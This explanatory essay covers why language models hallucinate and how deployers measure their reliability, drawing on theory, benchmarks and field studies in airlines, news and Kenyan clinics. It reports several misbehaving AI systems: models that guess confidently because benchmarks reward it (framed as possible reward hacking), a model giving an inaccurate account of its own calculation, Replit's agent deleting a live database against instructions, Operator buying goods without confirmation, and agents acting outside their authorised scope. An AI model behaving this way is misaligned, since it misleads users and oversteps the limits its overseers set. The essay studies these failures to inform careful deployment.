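A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training text always gives a date, the model's answers are always above the threshold and the text's never are, so δ equals 1 and the bound is below zero. A model can therefore avoid false statements, but only by departing from the frequencies in its training text.

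Pretraining discourages such departures. If raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold would make the model fit the text better, further training tends to make that change, which pushes δ towards 0. Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions, which were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after post-training.

### Facts that appear once

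Real training text contains some birthdays many times, some once and some never. Nobody can count the missing ones directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance of encountering one. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, her next sighting has about a 20% chance of being a species new to her.

Kalai and Vempala applied this estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Suppose one in five birthday statements in the training data is about a person whose birthday appears only once. Then about one in five future birthday questions will be about someone the model has never encountered, and a calibrated base model will get nearly all of those wrong. The facts that appear once are used only to estimate how often the model will be asked about facts it never saw. Its errors come from those unseen facts, and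 it may perfectly remember the ones that appeared once.

The 2025 theorem adds users' questions and "I don't know" to this picture, and includes a correction for the amount of data. For birthdays, with a share s of facts seen once and N training examples, it is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. If s is 20% and δ is 0, the bound is about 18% with 100 million examples but only 8% with a million. With 1,000 examples, the correction is larger than 100%, so there is no useful bound.

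The theorem assumes that each fact is random and independent of the others, that it can be written in only one way, and that the training text contains no errors. It also assumes that the mix of questions users ask matches the mix in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the text has errors, the mix of questions differs, or a fact has several wordings.

Independence is a more serious restriction. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) repeats the original work's distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts. A model has to observe arbitrary facts, such as a passenger's booking number, while systematic facts, such as the price of a £200 ticket after a 10% discount, follow from rules. The share of prices that appear only once in the training text gives no lower limit on errors about systematic facts, because a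 model can work out a price it has never seen.

Another problem is how the original framework defines a fact. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, the framework has no separate notion of truth and counts any statement that could occur in the source documents as a fact. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. If an airline's old policy page were among the documents, the old rules would count as facts. The 2025 version avoids this by letting researchers define errors however they like, but it still assumes that the training text contains no errors.

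Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship directly by training very simple models on 10,000 film records. Each record listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and the models chose each item using only the one before it. Miao and Kearns repeated some records more than others to vary the share that appeared only once, from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to 50%.

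At the top of that range, the bound holds only if miscalibration makes up the other 50 points, and miscalibration did rise along with the share of facts seen once. When Miao and Kearns tried to turn the bound into an exact formula, its coefficients varied greatly between models and datasets, so they treat it as a qualitative guide. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.)

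Miao and Kearns also confirmed a less obvious prediction, that if calibration forces a model to make false statements, making it less well calibrated in the right way should reduce them. They repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the model overconfident about facts it had learned well. False statements fell by up to 40%, with significant reductions in six of eight configurations. Here the explanation led to a repair, although only someone who trains the model can use it.

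The theory's predictions are much weaker for a deployer. The bound applies to calibrated base models, but deployers mostly use post-trained ones, which Kalai and colleagues say should be poorly calibrated if post-training has worked. Neither a low nor a high error rate would count against the theory, since a model with a low rate might have a large δ and the theorem gives only a minimum.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that most publications appear many times in training text, on authors' web pages and in other papers' reference lists. A model should therefore have seen few of them only once, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause could be a poor representation, since a neural network stores titles less dependably than a database does. They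 may be right, but a deployer who looked for risky topics by the share of facts seen once would have missed one of the best-known failures.

A poor representation can also warn of likely errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. An airline might therefore expect errors if its chatbot has to compare two booking codes character by character, and could give that job to ordinary software.

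*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that a model can't always avoid errors by covering less ground. For any error rate above zero, it constructs a collection of artificial languages for which no method can achieve a lower rate, however narrow its output. Because these languages were built for the proof, the result is hard to apply to refund questions.

### Rewards for guessing

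Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. In their survey of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit.

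They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last two rows are calculated from their results.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Net score if each error costs one point | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Share of attempted answers that were wrong | 57% | 79% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

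Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test will mark errors. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs L points, a model with a probability p of being right should answer when

p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of three points, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered the models' accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points. When the instructions stated the marking scheme, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

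With a stated penalty of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model will be cautious enough just because the prompt describes the penalty for a mistake.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise caution, but not that they are the main reason current models guess, since developers can also train and select models on other measures. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Vempala calls that work "entirely theoretical". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing but don't separate the two by experiment. It proposes doing so by comparing questions about real but obscure items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally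 unable to retrieve an answer to either kind of question, but the honest response is different.

Kalai and colleagues do not think false statements are inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that a model can always abstain. A deployer can easily test whether a model abstains by asking it questions with no answer, such as one about a discount the airline has never offered.

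### The pull of likely text

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that pretraining a model to predict internet text would still affect it when people used it for something else. They predicted that a model would do better on tasks that are common online, on inputs that are likely as text, and on questions whose correct answer is likely text. They expected the likelihood of the answer to matter even when it has nothing to do with the task.

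One test used a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "uryyb". The decoding procedure is the same whether the message is a likely sequence of words or an unlikely one. But GPT-4 decoded likely messages correctly 51% of the time and unlikely ones only 13% of the time.

GPT-4 also did much worse when the cipher moved letters by two places instead of 13. The two ciphers are equally easy for a simple program, but people often use the 13-place version online to hide spoilers. GPT-4 was also better at applying the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula than a formula of the same form with less familiar numbers.

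Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how this could happen. Suppose the coded letters favour the right word over a rival by 3 to 1, but the rival is ten times as common in that kind of sentence. The combined odds are 3 to 10, so the right word has about a 23% chance. If both words were equally common, the right word would have a 75% chance.

Reasoning step by step helps, but it didn't remove the effect of output probability in later tests. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) found that GPT-4's accuracy on ciphers ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the output was. McCoy and colleagues then tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was far better than earlier models on many rare tasks. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Those results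 are two years old, and newer models may decode such messages almost perfectly.

As a theory should, this explanation led to surprising predictions about untested inputs, and the experiments could have refuted them. It is less suited to predicting single failures, because nobody can calculate how likely the correct answer is without already knowing that answer. It also predicts only whether failures will be more or less common, not how often they will occur.

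Deployers can still use the theory to design tests. Suppose most airlines let customers claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and one doesn't. The theory predicts that this airline's chatbot will tend to give the common rule, even with the correct policy in its prompt. The airline could check by giving the model two versions of the policy, one common and one unusual, and asking the same questions about each. Testing the model on past customer messages might never reveal the problem.

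### Inside the model

A model's internal calculations might show more directly why it fails. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They approximated parts of the network with units called features, which are easier to interpret. One feature might respond to a famous athlete. They traced the paths of influence between features that led to an answer, called circuits, and then tested their account by strengthening or suppressing features in the model.

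"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. When a prompt named a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppressed this default and the model answered. When the prompt used an invented name, Michael Batkin, the default stayed on and the model said it didn't know. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, Haiku claimed that Batkin played chess.

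This suggests that some false statements arise because a familiar name can switch off the default even when the model doesn't know the particular fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. If the same mechanism works in other subjects, a nurse shouldn't trust the model on an obscure detail about a drug just because the drug is familiar. The counts of facts seen once don't capture this effect, because they treat every unseen fact alike.

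In the work on addition, which Schneider cites, Haiku added 36 and 59 by using one path to estimate the total and another to work out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1. A deployer who checks a sum by reading the model's explanation may therefore be checking steps that the model never used. The circuit also suggests a testable prediction. If the rough estimate is sometimes too far off, some wrong totals should have the right last digit but be off by exactly ten.

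These studies explain little of what a model does. The researchers got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered only part of the computation. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours, so an airline with 100,000 messages a month couldn't use the method to screen them. Because the researchers mostly explained selected examples, the studies don't provide a failure rate for new prompts.

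A less demanding option is to train a small program, called a probe, to recognise from a model's internal activity when an answer is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this activity carries information about accuracy. However, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that probes trained on one dataset often failed on others, so distribution shift is a problem for probes too.

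To show that internal evidence is worth collecting, researchers would have to compare it with an outside predictor, such as the demand scales, on the same new benchmark. Neither the circuit studies nor Orgad and colleagues made that comparison. The 2026 study of fake citations examines the model's internal state as one of four tests of an explanation, not to forecast which citations will be false. Researchers have therefore used internal methods to explain some failures convincingly, but they have not yet shown that these methods give a deployer better warnings than ordinary testing.

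### A mechanics of learning

Circuit studies examine one finished model at a time. Simon and colleagues hope for a more general theory of how neural networks learn, which they call "learning mechanics". They argue that the main obstacle is complexity, not opacity, since a developer can record every weight and every update during training. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging, and compare each with a part of physics.

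| Line of evidence | Example from neural networks | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with exact solutions | Networks with all nonlinear steps removed | The hydrogen atom |
| Simplifying limits | Networks of infinite width | A gas with infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, which relate error to the size of a model and its training | Boyle's law |
| Study of training settings | Rules for carrying settings from small models to large ones | Scaling analysis |
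| Universal behaviour | Different models forming similar internal representations | Critical phenomena |

The first line includes some precise predictions. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by two adjustable weights, which start out equal. It has to learn a pattern of strength s. If u is the product of the weights, then training in very small steps gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. If u starts at 0.001, the network takes about 7.5 times as long to half-learn a pattern of strength 1 as one of strength 10. In larger networks of this kind, under suitable starting conditions, each pattern follows its own curve, so the network learns the strongest patterns first. Simon and colleagues report similar behaviour in realistic networks, which often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

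They want learning mechanics to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. By "fundamental" they mean that it should start from a basic description of training, and by "comprehensive" that it should cover the training process, the internal representations and the final weights in one account. "Useful" includes helping people design better datasets and giving work on AI safety a rigorous foundation.

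These standards overlap with what a theory of reliability needs, especially numerical predictions and stated limits. But Simon and colleagues look for coarse statistics of the whole system, and prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to worst-case guarantees. They compare such a theory to a map, which would be useless if it were as detailed as the world. A deployer worried about one false promise in 100,000 messages needs the detail that this kind of theory leaves out.

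Critics argue that the theory of training dynamics has mostly explained results that experimenters already had, and has given engineers little that they use. The main exception is the method for carrying training settings from small models to large ones, which engineers could also have found by experiment or with much simpler models. Critics also object that such a theory wouldn't show which procedures a particular model has learned, so it couldn't be used to audit one.

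Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little role in everyday practice and that no unified framework exists for the nonlinear cases that most resemble real networks. They see learning mechanics as a partner to the study of circuits, much as physics supports biology.

Some sceptics think the missing piece is a theory of data, because a model's success on a new task must depend partly on what that task shares with its training text. Nobody has such a theory yet, but it could help deployers identify which tasks are alike for a model. A hospital could then choose which past results to use in judging the model's reliability on a question about a child's dose.

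### Why an average doesn't identify a wrong answer

Scaling laws, which are among the best-tested results in this field, predict a model's average loss. The loss on a single word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The average covers an enormous number of words, and very different models can have the same average loss.

Take 100 questions with one-word answers, and two models that have the same average loss on them.

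| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 80% on every question | 99% on 90 questions, about 12% on the other ten |
| Average loss | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Right answers if the decoder samples | About 80 | About 90 |
| Right answers if it takes the likeliest word | 100 | 90, if a wrong word is likelier on the other ten |

A law that predicted an average loss of 0.223 would be exactly right about both models, but it wouldn't show that D has ten bad questions or which ones they are. Average loss would also give a deployer no reason to prefer either model, although C could answer every question correctly with the right decoder.

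Researchers could fit a separate law for each kind of question, including questions about children's doses. That would give the hospital something like a life table, and perhaps a forecast for the next model. But the reference-class problem would remain, and each law would still describe an average.

The problem is worse in long answers, where most words are easy to predict and only a few matter. Suppose one word of a 100-word reply states a dose, and a new version of the model gives the correct dose a probability of 10% instead of 90%. This raises the average loss per word by only (ln 9)/100, or about 0.02. If the new version is slightly better at predicting the other 99 words, its average loss will fall overall, even though the nurse will usually get the wrong dose.

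## Whether measured reliability holds in real use

Hospitals, news readers and software companies already rely on language models, although nobody can fully predict when the models will fail. Relying on them might be reasonable if careful tests find few failures and the results hold in ordinary use. Laboratory tests now cover repeated runs, reworded requests and broken tools as well as accuracy. Evidence from real use is scarcer, and most of it concerns models from 2025.

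### Measuring more than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues published their tests in February 2026 and revised them in June. The tests covered 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released since early 2024, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Each model worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The 26 tasks from τ-bench involve simulated airline customers who want refunds, cancellations or changes to their bookings. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. Agents rated their own confidence after finishing, and GPT-4o judged whether they had broken any rules.

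These tests produced twelve metrics in four groups, which the researchers call dimensions.

| Dimension | Metrics | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome each time, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar cost | Outcomes still vary a lot between runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, format changes and rewording | Most models cope with faults and new formats, but many are sensitive to wording |
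| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Calibration has improved, discrimination only on τ-bench |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule, severity of violations | Recent models break fewer rules |

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. (The overall score leaves out safety, so the fall in violations doesn't count towards it.)

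Model A scores 1.0 on outcome consistency, and model B, whose failures are random, scores 0.36. Five runs aren't quite enough to measure this. Applying the formula directly to five runs of B gives about 0.49 on average, because a few runs can agree by chance. Outcome consistency was low for every model tested. Agents were more consistent in which actions they chose than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to attempt a task.

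Surprisingly, rewording a request caused more trouble than breaking a tool. On τ-bench, most leading models handled rewording well, but on GAIA several became much less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does little damage. An agent searching the web can take many steps based on a misreading.

Every agent was badly overconfident on τ-bench, although newer Claude models were somewhat better. For most models, setting aside low-confidence tasks raised accuracy on the rest no more than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to identify their own failures. An airline that used another model's confidence to decide which customers to send to a clerk might gain almost nothing.

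Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used two benchmarks and only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. They chose the metrics partly by judgement and used a language model to grade the safety results. Running the models at temperature zero may also have made them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

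The airline results also come from only 26 tasks. If an agent always solves 21 of them, its success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be between 62% and 91%. Running each task five times shows how much the agent varies, but it doesn't add new kinds of customer. The general pattern across 15 models is therefore better evidence than a small difference between two of them.

### Would a better model solve the problem?

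Some people object that separate reliability tests are unnecessary because a capable enough model will also be reliable. A model that is always right is also consistent, and it can correctly state 100% confidence in every answer.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current models don't reach on realistic agent tasks. Below that, two equally accurate models can still differ, as models A and B do. One may lose far more accuracy than the other when users reword their requests. The researchers also expect benchmark designers to keep writing harder tasks as models improve, so perfect scores will remain rare.

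I think the reply is right but understates the objection. At 99% accuracy, even a model that fails at random has an outcome consistency of 0.96. A company that sorts support messages would gain more from extra accuracy than from extra predictability. Extra accuracy wouldn't be enough for an agent that can delete a database, since one unforeseen failure in 1,000 jobs could cost more than the other 999 saved.

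Higher reliability scores aren't always better. Someone who uses a model to think of product names wants different answers each time, so Rabanser and colleagues let users leave out metrics that conflict with their purpose.

### When the marking is wrong

Flaws in a test can distort its measure of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 τ-bench tasks, which had problems such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was much better on the remaining 26 tasks than on the full set, and nearly all the agents also looked safer and more predictable, especially in calibration.

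A bad answer key can distort measurements of calibration. If an agent is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to its answers, but the key wrongly rejects a fifth of its correct answers, its measured accuracy falls to 72% and it looks overconfident by 18 points. A deployer might then stop trusting confidence scores that were accurate.

Coding benchmarks have had similar flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so a deployer can't simply adjust the score up or down.

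People who score real conversations also disagree. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 interviews conducted by a company's voice-and-video agent. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall score. After adjusting for differences between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito estimated that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026, which is less than the gap between the two reviewers. A change in who did the reviewing had hidden much of that improvement in the raw scores.

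The agent's reliability also changed noticeably between the company's logged updates. If this is common, deployers have to sample ordinary use between updates as well as retest after each one. The paper is preliminary, covers one agent, and doesn't show what caused the changes.

### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest studies of answers from consumer AI assistants, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences and included "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and added opinion.

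They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included missing sources and sources that didn't support the claim. Accuracy problems affected 20% and missing context 14%.

| Assistant | Answers with a significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
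| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's sourcing accounts for much of the overall failure rate of 45%, which falls to about 34% without Gemini. The relevant rate also depends on what counts as a failure. The 20% figure is more relevant to a reader who wants only the facts, while the 31% figure matters to a journalist who plans to cite the source.

The rate also depended heavily on the question. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup. Assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and questions that mixed fact with opinion. These results are a useful start on a reference class for news, although each percentage comes from only about 90 answers.

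The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, which included some that broadcasters added themselves. This refusal rate of 0.5% was down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. In a like-for-like comparison of the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems also fell between the two studies, from 51% to 37%.

The study has some weaknesses. The broadcasters' own journalists marked the answers, and broadcasters have a commercial interest in how assistants use their work. The prompts included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few readers would add. The answers also date from May and June 2025, so the percentages don't show how often today's assistants fail.

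In 2025, a newsroom could still reasonably have decided not to publish language models' answers unchecked. But nobody had weighted the 30 test questions by how often people ask them, so the newsroom couldn't have concluded that 45% of its own readers' questions would get bad answers.

### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship treat most patients. It built a tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during a visit. The officer makes every decision, but the tool shows a green tick when it finds no problems, a yellow bell with advice the officer can ignore, or a red alert with a warning the officer must read before continuing.

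*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it.

Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They avoided a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. These figures imply that the doctors found diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 55% and 48%, respectively.

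Part of the benefit came from how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left almost as many serious warnings unresolved as those who couldn't. Managers then coached them and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and the effect grew. Tests before release had also missed that the tool responded too slowly to help when many clinicians used it at once. Engineers had to rewrite the code to bring the average wait below three seconds.

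OpenAI funded this study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who marked the notes. The blind marking reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. Korom and colleagues also had language models mark the visits. GPT-4.1's marks showed larger benefits than the doctors' marks, with 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors.

Fewer errors in the notes do not necessarily mean healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians didn't. Chance could explain the difference. A second randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), therefore used patients' health as its main measure.

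| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits, 5,666 of them marked | 9,347 patients in the main analysis |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and comparison with colleagues | Nothing extra |
| Main measure | Errors in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |

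Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of the 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool. But the uncertainty range for the estimate ran from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the trial doesn't show that the tool helped patients recover. It may have had a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

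In a review of 2,000 visits, experts again rated the recorded diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when clinicians had the tool. Antibiotics cost about 15 US cents less per patient with the tool, while the model cost about 4 cents.

In another review, experts rated 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They judged 91.8% safe and appropriate or mostly so, 4% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Given the sample size, the last figure could plausibly be between 3.1% and 5.6%. Because the review covered only red alerts, it can't show how often the tool displayed a green tick when the clinician had made a dangerous mistake, which anyone deploying a checker needs to know.

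Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm due to the tool, but warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. By the 3/n bound, the rate of such harm could still be as high as about one in 1,600 after no cases among 4,693 patients, even if every patient counts as an independent test. Penda has over 1,000 visits a day, so that rate would mean more than 200 cases a year. The researchers cite an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

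Together, the two studies give a similar clinic good reason to expect better notes and fewer recognisable errors if it trains its staff and keeps clinicians in charge. They don't justify letting GPT-4o treat patients alone. They also don't show how a newer model would perform, though Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to be better.

### Assistance and automation

Rabanser and colleagues argue that deployers should require more reliability from agents that act more independently. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be useful if a programmer reads its suggestions before using them, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable in a system that changes live software overnight.

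At Penda, the model checks the clinician's work, and the clinician can reject the model's advice when it is bad. When the model misses a mistake, the patient gets the care the clinician would have given anyway, unless having the model has made the clinician less careful. This arrangement can do some good even with a fairly unreliable model.

However, the red-alert review suggests that people are poor at deciding when to follow the advice. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. They had rated only 82 pieces of advice as neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions involved advice rated mostly safe or better. Ignoring good advice seems to have been a more common problem in these clinics than automation bias, though automation bias is still a real danger.

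The news assistants are closer to automation, because no editor sees the answer before the reader does. Readers could check the sources, but many may see no need. The EBU cites a BBC survey in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how much human oversight a system needs. *READY or Not* (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical auditing cases. Two had almost the same accuracy without human help, about 73%, but the paper found that systems with such similar accuracy can need very different amounts of oversight to reach a given level of reliability.

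Differences in discrimination could have this effect. An agent with 73% accuracy makes about 200 errors in 750 cases. A person who checked the 300 least confident cases would catch all the errors if each had a lower confidence score than every correct answer, but only about 80 if the scores were uninformative.

### Incidents without a denominator

Well-known failures are weaker evidence than they seem. In its bereavement fare case, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and the tribunal rejected this. Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a report that cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking its user to confirm. In 2026, agents under test also acted outside their authorised scope.

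These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because nobody has published the number of chatbot conversations, reports or coding jobs that went well. One known false promise from Air Canada's chatbot would be alarming in 1,000 answers, but in ten million it would suggest that the chatbot was very reliable, or perhaps that few of the other customers it misled went to a tribunal. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports only to classify the causes of failures.

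Rabanser and colleagues also match several incidents to metrics that could have given a warning. For instance, rewording the instruction not to delete the database might have shown that Replit's agent didn't always obey it. These matches are plausible, but the researchers made them after the incidents and didn't rerun the systems involved. A fairer test would measure many agents before release and check whether those with poor scores later caused more incidents per use.

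### What standards bodies and insurers want

Standards bodies have begun to ask for evidence specific to each use. Pan and colleagues describe a 2026 draft from NIST called the TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). It has four stages: state the objectives, build evaluations that suit the context, apply the measurements, and question the resulting evidence. An airline that followed it would need more than a model's score on a public benchmark. It would have to define what counts as a false promise, test its chatbot on messages like those its customers send, and then ask what the results don't cover.

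Pan and colleagues also recommend a written "reliability case", similar to a safety case, that lists the operating conditions, the measurements and the changes that would make the evidence out of date. For example, Penda's tool can switch between models, so a reliability case for it would have to name the model.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes something similar for banks and other financial firms. Testers would run each task repeatedly and report consistency, rule compliance, blocked actions, the severity of errors and how quickly the agent returned to a safe state. They would set a minimum result for each measure before the tests began and wouldn't combine the measures into one score.

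An agent that scores 0.98 for consistency, 0.97 for robustness and 0.60 for compliance has a respectable average of 0.85, but it breaks its rules in 40% of tasks, which no bank should accept. The profile is a proposal, not a regulator's rule, and it still needs evidence that agents which pass cause fewer losses.

Insurers have a more direct interest in estimating the failure rate accurately, because they lose money when they underestimate it. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but not thousands of losses from a single AI provider's mistake.

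That concern is more about linked failures than frequent ones. An insurer might cover 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year to a chatbot's mistakes. If the losses are independent, the insurer will rarely pay more than $20 million in a year. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and an update can break every chatbot at once, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then $1 billion in one year. The insurer couldn't tell which of these risks it was covering from a failure rate measured at one company, however accurate.
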